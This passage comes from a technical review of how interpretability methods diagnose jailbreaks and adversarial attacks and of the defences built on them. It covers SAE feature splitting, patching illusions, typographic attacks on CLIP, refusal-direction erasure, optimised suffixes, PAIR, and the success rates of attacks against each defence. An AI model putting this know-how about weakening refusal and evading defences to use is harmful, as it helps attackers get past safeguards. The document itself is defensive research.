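A feature-level diagnosis of a jailbreak can change with the size of the dictionary, even when the model and the jailbreak stay the same. A larger dictionary often uses several latents for a concept that a smaller one represents with a single latent, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for dangerous requests and one for question marks, and on every prompt a jailbreak lowers the first by 3 and the second by 0.5. Ranking the latents by average change puts dangerous requests first. Now suppose a larger dictionary has ten latents for ten kinds of danger, each active on a tenth of the prompts. Each of these falls by only 0.3 on average, so the same ranking puts question marks first.

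An SAE's random starting weights also affect which features it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in these weights. Those with 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Feature counts, such as the one Bereska and colleagues use, also depend on the SAE's settings.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual latents are reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on 5 million tokens achieved much of the performance of one trained on 500 million on reconstruction and several other tests, but more data continued to make individual latents substantially more reproducible. Suresh and colleagues argue that the space covered by a whole set of latents is more consistent than the latents themselves. If so, a finding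 about a group of related latents is safer than a finding about one of them.

### Changing the output by the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching the model's own activations, which seems to avoid these problems, can still mislead when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Their simplest example is a network that has three hidden units and returns the number it receives. Its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3.

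| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 3 normally carries the input number. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 is always zero on real inputs. The patch copies the sum of units 1 and 2 from the second run into the first by adding 2 to each. The output becomes 5, as it would if this direction stored the input, even though unit 3 hasn't changed.

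Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something away, and must predict that Mary receives it. The researchers used gradient descent to find directions that seemed to carry the order of the two names. The figures measure how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

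| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, like unit 1 in the example. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

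Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the test splits unit 3 into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. Patching the first part alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 would fail the test too. They add that the feed-forward patch changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

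The objection shows that this test isn't enough to reject a direction, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole feed-forward layer had no useful effect. One possible explanation is that the layer contains two signals about name order that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because the same would have to be true of many other layers.

### How common are false routes?

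Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several standard interventions produce activations unlike those of any normal run. This is often harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute, but it is dangerous when the unusual activation starts a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger.

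In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how often researchers would be fooled. The pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts, so they don't change the models' answers. In a task of choosing between "he" and "she", gradient-based searches for a direction mostly found the planted pathways, which accounted for 81 to 100 per cent of the successful patches, except when the pathway kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from normal ones didn't reliably expose the false successes.

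The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. But this check almost never detects a pathway that combines normal values in an abnormal way, so it can't rule out false pathways.

Copying a whole activation from a real run gives more reliable evidence than adding a direction chosen because it changes the output. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that steering along geometrically different directions increases refusal in much the same way. Increasing refusal by steering along a direction therefore doesn't show that the model uses that direction, or that a jailbreak weakens it.

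### Ways to strengthen the evidence

Comparing a method's results with those from random directions can show that it finds more than chance would. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) searched a vision model for latents that match broad categories of objects. At the strictest threshold, it found 479 matches among 491,520 SAE latents and 6 among the same number of random directions. Latents can therefore be meaningful even if another SAE would divide the concepts differently.

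Agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence. Makelov and colleagues derived a second residual-stream direction from the attention heads known to use the name order, without searching for an effect on the output. Its cosine similarity to the first was 0.78, compared with a typical value of about 0.03 for random directions.

Researchers can sometimes avoid estimating features. Stevinson and colleagues read the direction for each class from the weights of an image classifier's last layer, so SAE errors could not affect the result. This rarely works in earlier layers, whose features have no labels.

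### A practical standard

How much evidence a diagnosis needs depends on the claim. To show that a direction can control a model's behaviour, it is enough that changing it works on new inputs and that random changes of equal size don't. The claim that an attack *works by* changing a feature should meet a higher standard:

1. **The effect holds on new attacks.** Researchers choose the feature using one set of attacks and test it on another. Restoring its normal value undoes many of the new attacks, and they report how many.
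2. **Ordinary disturbances don't explain it.** Random noise of the same size, or harmless rewording of a prompt, doesn't change the feature as much. Restoring unrelated features by the same amount doesn't undo the attack.
3. **The route is one the model uses.** The patched values come from real runs where possible. If the evidence is a single direction, patching the whole activation at the same place has a similar effect.
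4. **The result doesn't depend on one dictionary.** SAEs with different sizes and starting weights lead to the same group of features, or a method without an SAE does.
5. **The label holds under attack.** Researchers check what the feature responds to on attacked inputs as well as on its top ordinary examples.

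## Has the diagnosis produced better defences for image models?

A defence based on internal features has to compete with adversarial training. Adversarial training changes a network's features, and even their number, but developers can apply it without knowing what any of the features are.

### What adversarial training achieves

The usual reference is *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's entries with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust entry for each dataset, with figures in per cent.

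| | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | CIFAR-100, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 75.3 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| Clean accuracy of the same network | 93.6 | 75.1 | 78.8 |
| Best clean accuracy of an ordinary network | 99.5 | 96.1 | 91.0 |

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attacks then available. Robust datasets and sharpness-aware minimisation both give results far below current figures at similar budgets.

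Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Part of the gap in the table arises because the best ordinary networks have different designs. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and results have improved since. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, using larger models and more synthetic training images. If the budgets were equal, that would be more than nine points above the leaderboard's best result.

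The leading entries include one step that acts on internal activations. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes a network that has already been adversarially trained and removes small deviations of its activations from their averages. The reasoning is that these deviations contribute little to normal accuracy but give an attacker something to exploit. The step treats all of them alike, so it can be applied without knowing which features an attack uses.

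### Filtering and suppressing activations

Earlier researchers tried to repair particular changes they saw inside attacked networks. In 2019, Xie and colleagues treated the effect of an attack on a layer's activations as noise to be filtered out. Their denoising block uses non-local filtering to replace the activations at each position in the image with a weighted average over many positions, then mixes the channels with a small convolution. Averaging should mostly cancel random false activations, but an attack isn't random, and an attacker who knows about the filter can look for changes that survive it.

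In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-Wise Activation Suppressing* (2021), Bai and colleagues found more specifically that activations were larger and more evenly spread across channels for attacked images than for clean ones. For example, three channels might have activations of 8, 1 and 1 on a clean image and 7, 5 and 5 on the attacked version. Adversarial training corrected the size of the activations but not their spread, so they added a module that selects which channels to suppress for each image.

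In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested this module and several successors, but not feature denoising. The table gives accuracy in per cent for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0 | 49.1 | 44.3 |
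| With channel suppression (2021) | 82.5 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| With separation and recalibration (2023) | 82.8 | 51.5 | 45.9 |
| With amplification and attenuation (2026) | 84.4 | 58.7 | 47.3 |

Channel suppression helped slightly against PGD but made the network less accurate under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues repeated the comparison with two networks, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, channel suppression did worse under AutoAttack than adversarial training alone. One likely weakness is that the module has to use the attacked image to choose which channels to suppress, so the attacker can influence the choice.

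The diagnosis may still have been accurate. Attacked images can activate channels more uniformly without that uniformity causing the errors. An attacker can also find a perturbation that avoids the pattern the module was built to correct.

*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) introduces a module that adjusts the activations responsible for errors instead of deleting them, on the premise that they also contain useful information. The paper reports improvements of up to 8.57 per cent, but in the retest the gain under AutoAttack was 1.6 points.

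Gonçalves and colleagues' module is trained to scale activations up in a way that makes the network's predictions worse, and down in a way that makes them better. On new images, it only scales them down. This raised accuracy by 9.5 points against PGD, but by only 3.0 points against AutoAttack, which is a stronger test.

Even the remaining 3.0 points may have little to do with correcting features. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.7 per cent, only 0.6 points lower than with it on. When they set the module to amplify the supposedly harmful activations, accuracy was 45.9 per cent, still above the 44.3 per cent with adversarial training alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from the extra training objectives, which also changed the rest of the network.

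Passing AutoAttack doesn't prove that a defence works either, because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks. *RobustBench* invites adaptive attacks for this reason. An earlier defence, k-WTA, kept only a layer's strongest activations and also seemed to suppress non-robust features. Later testing showed that it had obscured the gradients attackers use.

### Written words that mislead CLIP

Diagnosis has worked better against typographic attacks, which use visible text to mislead a model. If someone sticks a note reading "banana" on another object, CLIP may classify the picture as a banana. This isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the note is plainly visible and changes the image more than a small pixel budget allows, but a person would still recognise the object.

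In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that read text in an image. They studied five versions of its image encoder, a vision transformer. The encoder processes image patches along with a class token, which collects information from the patches through attention heads and becomes the model's summary of the image.

To find where the text enters this summary, they wrote an incorrect class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. The object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and was more than 99 per cent accurate at the end. Attention layers raised the accuracy of both probes,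 while feed-forward layers tended to lower it, so they could focus their search on attention heads.

A probe shows that information is present at a layer but not which head put it there. Hufe and colleagues therefore added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}.$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the head's attention from the class token to patch $t$ of image $x$. If a head gives the patches 0.5 of its attention in total, and 0.4 goes to patches with text, that image adds 0.8 to the score. If the head instead spreads its attention evenly over the patches, and the text fills two of 14 rows, the image adds only about 0.14. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All were in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve rapidly only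 after these heads.

### Removing the heads

High attention to text doesn't prove that a head causes the error, so the next step tests each candidate by ablation:

1. Rank all the heads by their scores.
2. Set the contribution of the highest-ranked head to the class token to zero, leaving its effect on the patches unchanged.
3. Keep this change if accuracy on images with misleading words improves. Otherwise, restore the head.
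4. Continue down the list until clean accuracy has fallen by one percentage point or ten heads in a row have failed to help.

The procedure needs labelled images to measure accuracy, but it doesn't retrain the model or use gradients. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 in per cent. For the blurred-text column, Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find and blur any writing in the image, and left the model unchanged.

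| Model | Heads ablated | Misleading word, original model | Misleading word, heads ablated | Misleading word, text blurred | Change in clean accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | +0.6 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | −0.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | −0.3 |

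Ablating at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points. The edit also worked on sets of photographs with handwritten notes, which Hufe and colleagues hadn't used to choose the heads. On the largest set, with 1,000 images, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points. The largest drop in accuracy on a clean dataset was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on pictures of aircraft.

They also applied the method to a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On a melanoma dataset, misleading words lowered accuracy from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent. Ablating the heads raised it to 81.4 per cent and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

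In a further experiment, Hufe and colleagues kept the chosen heads but varied how much the class token attended to itself instead of to the patches. The attacks weakened as its attention to itself increased and strengthened as it decreased, which supports the causal explanation that these heads carry the text into the summary.

The main drawback is that the model becomes much worse at reading. On a word-recognition test, accuracy fell by roughly 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the number of possible words. The edit therefore suits a skin-lesion classifier better than a system that has to read signs.

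Blurring the text also protected all five models better than removing CLIP's attention heads did, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Blurring requires running a text detector on every image, while removing the heads adds no work once it is done. But someone who only wanted the highest accuracy on this test wouldn't need to know anything about the heads.

### Finding the heads without labels

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, argued that Dyslexify's search may rely on correlation rather than causation. A head can attend to a patch with text but pass on something other than the text's appearance. For example, it might only register that part of the object is covered.

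This criticism applies more to the ranking than to the final choice of heads, because Dyslexify selects a head for removal only if removing it improves accuracy. The search could still miss important heads that rank low, since it stops after ten heads in a row fail this test.

Liu and colleagues instead examine what each head writes. They train a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE but with separate latents for each attention head, on unlabelled images. For each latent $c$ they collect the $N$ images that activate it most and calculate a Clarity Score:

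$$CS(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos(e_i, e_j),$$

where $e_i$ is CLIP's summary of image $i$. A latent for Siamese cats gets a high score because its images look alike. A latent for writing may respond to a book cover, a watermark and a product label, which have little else in common, so its score is low. The method averages the scores for each head and selects heads more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. It then turns all of the class token's attention in those heads away from the patches.

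A second version of the method adds words to images at known positions and uses gradients to measure how much the text contributes to each latent. Choosing its cut-off requires a small set of images with added words. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five CLIP models. The middle columns are for two sets of photographs with misleading notes, and the last is for a set in which an image-editing model added signs, watermarks and other text.

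| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | PAINT | Varied synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Gradient score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The new scores did better on two of these sets and about as well on PAINT, where Dyslexify's originally published results average 72.2 per cent. The Clarity Score reduced accuracy on clean images more in the largest model than on average, by 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues cut this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on images without text, but this gave up some of the protection.

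They also ran a control that Dyslexify lacks, suppressing 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each model. On average, this changed accuracy on images with misleading text by −5.1 to +7.9 points. Suppressing the heads chosen by Clarity Score raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. Suppressing random sets also reduced clean accuracy much more, on average, than suppressing the chosen heads. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter for these attacks specifically.

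The result depends less on the sparse dictionary than it might seem. Using labelled images, Liu and colleagues measured how much suppressing each head on its own helped, then compared this with how each method ranked the heads. In ViT-B, the rank correlation was 0.57 for the gradient score and 0.65 for a simpler gradient method that used no dictionary. The Clarity Score, which needs the dictionary, reached 0.71 in ViT-B but only 0.40 in ViT-H.

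The Clarity Score can also fail if the images used to calculate it repeat the same few words. CLIP rates images containing the same word as similar, so a latent for writing then looks like a latent for one kind of object. When Liu and colleagues used only five words, the correlation in ViT-H fell to zero. Using a model trained without captions to compare the images avoided the problem.

### Why the same approach fails against pixel perturbations

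Researchers can name and test reading as a separate ability. They can add a word to a picture, keep the rest the same, and score a head on the patches that they know contain the word. A PGD perturbation can change every pixel, and nobody can list the patterns it contains, so researchers have no equivalent set of patches for scoring a head.

The route is also narrow in CLIP, where a few attention heads carry most of the information about the text into one summary token. Suri and Evans's failed attempt at pruning suggests that an ordinary classifier has many routes, so if a defender blocks one, an attacker can use PGD to search for another.

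Finally, an object classifier can usually do its job without reading text in the image, but many of the patterns that PGD flips help it classify ordinary photographs, so removing them lowers clean accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a classifier has to give up a hundred weak clues to become robust, even though together they are its most accurate source of information.

Text attacks are harder to remove from systems that use more than the summary token. Many models that answer questions about images pass all the patches to a language model, and Hufe and colleagues warn that the text can still reach the language model through them. Liu and colleagues tested their approach on three families of such models. It gave modest improvements in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL but no significant improvement in InternVL3.5. In one comparison, random heads from the same layers worked about as well on two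 of the three attack sets.

The tests also make text attacks look easier to defend against than they may be. AutoAttack searches for a new perturbation against each defended network, while both studies of CLIP used fixed collections of misleading text. An attacker can search without gradients by trying different words, sizes, positions and styles of writing and keeping those that work, although Hufe and colleagues say adaptive attacks weren't feasible because adding text isn't differentiable. Neither study tested this kind of search. Liu and colleagues name handwriting, extreme distortion and very low contrast as plausible ways around their defence.

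## Has the diagnosis produced better defences for language models?

Researchers knew which attention heads in CLIP read misleading words, so they could protect the model by removing a few heads. In the closest equivalent for language models, Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the attention that adversarial suffixes attract, which at least halved the suffixes' success with little loss of ability. Most other defences protect refusal more generally. Some train a model to keep refusing when something disturbs its activations, some push the activations back toward refusal while the model runs, and others only monitor the activations for signs of harm.

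### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built a defence on the refusal direction. They took four kinds of successful jailbreaks in three chat models and reset the activations along this direction to their average for harmful requests without a jailbreak. The attacks then mostly failed. This doesn't prove that the jailbreaks had worked by weakening the direction, because adding the direction makes a model refuse harmless requests too. But it suggested a way to imitate an attack during training that takes little compute.

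Their method erases the direction on a random share $p$ of the harmful training requests and trains the model to refuse anyway:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\,p \log P_\theta(y \mid H - R) + (1-p)\log P_\theta(y \mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid H)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the model's activations on the request, $H - R$ is the same activations without the refusal direction, and $y$ is the desired reply, which is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. The refusal direction changes as the weights change, so the method recalculates it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

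The table compares this with more generic training. It shows the average attack success rate across the four kinds of attack, in per cent, and the number of passes through the model per training step.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 70.9 | 34.8 | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 16.5 | 41.6 | 26.5 | 1 / 1 |
| Against optimised suffixes (R2D2) | 12.4 | 27.2 | – | 2,566 / 6 |
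| Against perturbed input vectors | 9.2 | 27.0 | 12.0 | 11 / 11 |
| Against perturbed activations | 9.0 | – | – | 11 / 11 |
| With the refusal direction erased | 7.8 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 1.5 / 1 |

Erasing the direction gave the lowest average for all three models, but on Llama 3 two generic methods came within 1.4 points. The clearest benefit is that it takes less computation, since the generic methods have to search for a harmful perturbation at every step and this method uses one that is already known. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by at most 0.7 points. Mistral answered 88.4 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 92.4 per cent and the same as after ordinary refusal training. The share hardly changed in the other two models.

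The comparison lacks a model trained the same way but with a random direction erased. Yu and colleagues did perturb models that hadn't had this training, using the refusal direction and 99 random ones, and found that the refusal direction from the last few layers was close to the most damaging. That supports their choice of direction, but the benefit of training against it could come partly from training against any disturbance.

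Three of the four attacks adapt their prompts to the target model, and the fourth is a fixed set of handwritten jailbreaks, so this was a harder test than a fixed list alone. However, none was designed specifically to defeat the defence. Yu and colleagues also attacked the models by erasing the refusal direction. This succeeded on 53.3 per cent of requests to the original Llama 3, 36.5 per cent after the best generic method and 10.4 per cent after their own training. We would expect a large advantage here because they had trained the model against exactly this change. The failures they examined often involved language very unlike the instructions used to calculate the direction, which suggests that the diagnosis covers only part of what an attack can change.

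### Training against changes nobody has named

Latent adversarial training needs no refusal direction. It searches for whatever change in the activations would most help an attacker, then trains the model to refuse despite it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used examples made up of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$. If $f$ is the part of the model before the perturbed layer and $g$ the part after it, each training step solves

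$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\big), \qquad \text{then reduces} \quad L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),\, y\big).$$

PGD finds the perturbation $\delta^{*}$ that makes the harmful reply most likely, and the weight update then makes the refusal more likely under that perturbation. In practice, the method perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once. It works like adversarial training for images, except that it perturbs a language model's activations instead of pixels.

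Sheshadri and colleagues combined training that perturbs a model's deeper activations with similar training on the input vectors. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of the most successful of six attacks fell from 48.8 to 6.8 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent after ordinary refusal training. The success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 19.7 to 0.9 per cent. The model's MMLU score dropped from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent, and it still answered 99.8 per cent of harmless requests. They don't report results for this model with training on input vectors alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from perturbing deeper activations. They also estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automated judge counted as successes had failed.

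A later retest found that latent adversarial training reduces some models' abilities much more than others'. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, scored safety as 100 minus the average harmfulness of replies to 12 kinds of jailbreak. The training raised Qwen2.5 7B's safety score from 53.3 to 79.5 and lowered its average ability by only 1.7 points. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety score from 67.5 to 99.8, but that model's score for following ordinary instructions fell from 84.5 to 17.4.

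### Breaking the harmful reply instead of restoring refusal

*Circuit breakers* take a different approach. Developers train the model so that its internal representation of harmful content no longer resembles the original one, which should stop it from producing a coherent harmful reply even if refusal fails. In the form that Assogba and colleagues used, the training loss is

$$c_s\, \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\, \lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert_2 ,$$

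where $x_s$ is harmful text, $x_r$ is ordinary text, and $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations before and after training. If the original activations for a harmful text are (3, 4), the first term disappears once training has turned them to (4, −3), which is at right angles. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. The weight $c_s$ falls during training and $c_r$ rises, so the emphasis moves from disruption to preserving ability.

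The circuit-breaker method needs examples of harmful text but no account of how a jailbreak works. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, which introduced the method in 2024, reports that the choice of training data affects which harmful inputs trigger the disruption. Some activation-based defences have performed worse under adaptive evaluation, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) concluded that the original tests may have overestimated how well this one works.

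In the 2026 retest, circuit breakers raised the safety scores of two Gemma 2 models and Qwen2.5 by 29 to 33 points, but raised Llama 3.1's by only 6.7. In the first three models, the fluency of replies to harmful requests fell from about 100 to below 4. Assogba and colleagues report this as severe damage, but the defence is supposed to garble those replies. Scores on ordinary tasks are better evidence of side effects. MMLU scores hardly changed in any of the four models, while instruction-following scores fell by 46 points in Gemma 2 9B and by 19 in Gemma 2 2B.

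### Steering with SAE latents

Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues found SAE latents that were active when a model refused unsafe prompts, then amplified them. According to a summary by Assogba and colleagues, this increased refusals, but stronger steering substantially lowered scores on tests such as MMLU.

The CC-Delta method chooses latents based on how a jailbreak changes them. It needs pairs of prompts, one containing only a harmful request and the other containing the same request word for word inside a jailbreak.

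1. For each latent, average its activation over the words of the request in both prompts, and subtract the jailbreak's average from the plain request's.
2. Discard latents that change in more than 95 per cent of pairs, since these probably respond to the format of jailbreaks in general.
3. Keep latents that shift consistently in one direction, using a statistical test corrected for the tens of thousands of latents tested.
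4. Rank these by their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and select the top $n$.
5. While the model runs, add a multiple $\alpha$ of the average shift to each selected latent.

The last step turns out not to need an SAE. The decoder adds up one fixed direction per latent, so adding fixed amounts to the latents is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activations:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \sum_{f \in \text{selected}} \Delta_f\, d_f ,$$

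where $\Delta_f$ is the average shift of latent $f$ and $d_f$ its decoder direction. Developers can calculate this vector once and avoid running the SAE, which would make the steering step 13 to 29 times slower. The SAE therefore contributes only a way of choosing the vector. Ordinary steering at the same layer also adds a fixed vector, the plain average difference between the two sets of activations, so comparing the two methods tests whether the choice by latents is better.

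Each cell of the table gives the safety score first and average ability second. Both steering methods use the safest settings Assogba and colleagues found that lowered none of the three ability scores by more than ten points.

| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
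| Ordinary steering | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

CC-Delta made every model safer than ordinary steering did, though the gain on Gemma 2 9B was only 0.4 points. The choice of latents matters, since on Llama 3.1 leaving out either the word-by-word comparison or the statistical filter worsened the balance of safety and ability, and leaving out both ruined the model's ability. These results are good evidence that the diagnosis improves steering.

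It is much weaker evidence for preferring steering to the alternatives. On Llama 3.1, a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly improved safety more than CC-Delta did, without reducing ability on these tests. On Qwen2.5, latent adversarial training scored higher than CC-Delta on both safety and ability. Assogba and colleagues also tried a commercial moderation filter that checks the prompt without looking inside the model. It scored 78.9 to 84.3 for safety, above CC-Delta in all four models at this setting. They assumed that the filter leaves ability unchanged, which ignores any harmless prompts it would block. CC-Delta can score well above the filter on safety, but only by reducing ability further.

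They did measure the steered models' false refusals, using about 16,000 OR-Bench prompts designed to provoke such refusals. As safety rose, the models' willingness to answer these prompts fell more slowly than their ability to follow instructions or write fluently.

A more adaptive test used PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites a request up to 20 times in response to the target's replies. PAIR lowered the undefended models' safety scores to between 17 and 22. With the ten-point limit on lost ability, CC-Delta raised them only to between 25 and 36, below the moderation filter's 36 to 39. With a 25-point limit, it reached 63 to 68 in three models and 34 in Gemma 2 9B, while ordinary steering reached 18 to 48. PAIR uses only the target's replies, so this doesn't show how well CC-Delta would work against an attacker with access to the weights and the steering vector.

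The selected latents are weaker evidence about the mechanism than the method's success might suggest. In Llama 3.1, all of the top 25 activated more weakly in jailbreaks, and 19 never activated at all, which fits the suppression that Swain and Dutta describe. But their descriptions include musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code. Effective steering also often required tens or hundreds of latents, consistent with the finding that restoring one safety feature rarely restores refusal.

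### Passing every activation through an SAE

In April 2026, Saiyed and colleagues tested an even less targeted use of SAEs. They replaced the activations at one middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on that. The method doesn't select any latents or change any weights. They hoped that forcing the activations through a few latents at a time would remove whatever an adversarial suffix relies on.

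They used 500 steps of a gradient-based search to make suffixes against each original model and against its SAE version, and tested both on about 218 harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

| Model | Plain request: original | Plain request: with SAE | Suffix for original, tested on original | Suffix for original, tested with SAE | Suffix for SAE version, tested with SAE |
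|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 8.3 | 53.2 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 1.8 | 77.3 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 10.1 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 16.1 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

The fourth column of figures is for an attacker who doesn't know about the SAE, and the fifth is for one who does (the adaptive case). Knowing about it made the attack considerably stronger on the two smaller Gemma models, but the success rate stayed well below its original level in every case. The main reported result is that the median fell from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent. The paper's text presents this as the adaptive case, but a caption presents it as transfer from the original model. The median of the adaptive results in the table is similar, at 20.0 per cent.

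The adaptive attack appears to have been weak. With the SAE in place, suffixes optimised against the two Llama models did worse than no suffix. An attacker can leave the suffix out, so the true success rate against Llama 3.1 8B with the SAE is at least 26.1 per cent, higher than the 18.8 per cent for plain requests to the original model.

Saiyed and colleagues argue that the defence doesn't work by hiding gradients, because the attacker can calculate them through the SAE, but those gradients can still be a poor guide. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE raised the search's loss by 31 per cent and made successive gradients more alike (their cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80), which they interpret as stagnation. When they ran the search for 1,500 steps instead of 500, suffixes made against the SAE version of this model worked on the original 64 per cent of the time, up from 24 per cent, so the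 shorter search had evidently stopped too soon to find strong suffixes.

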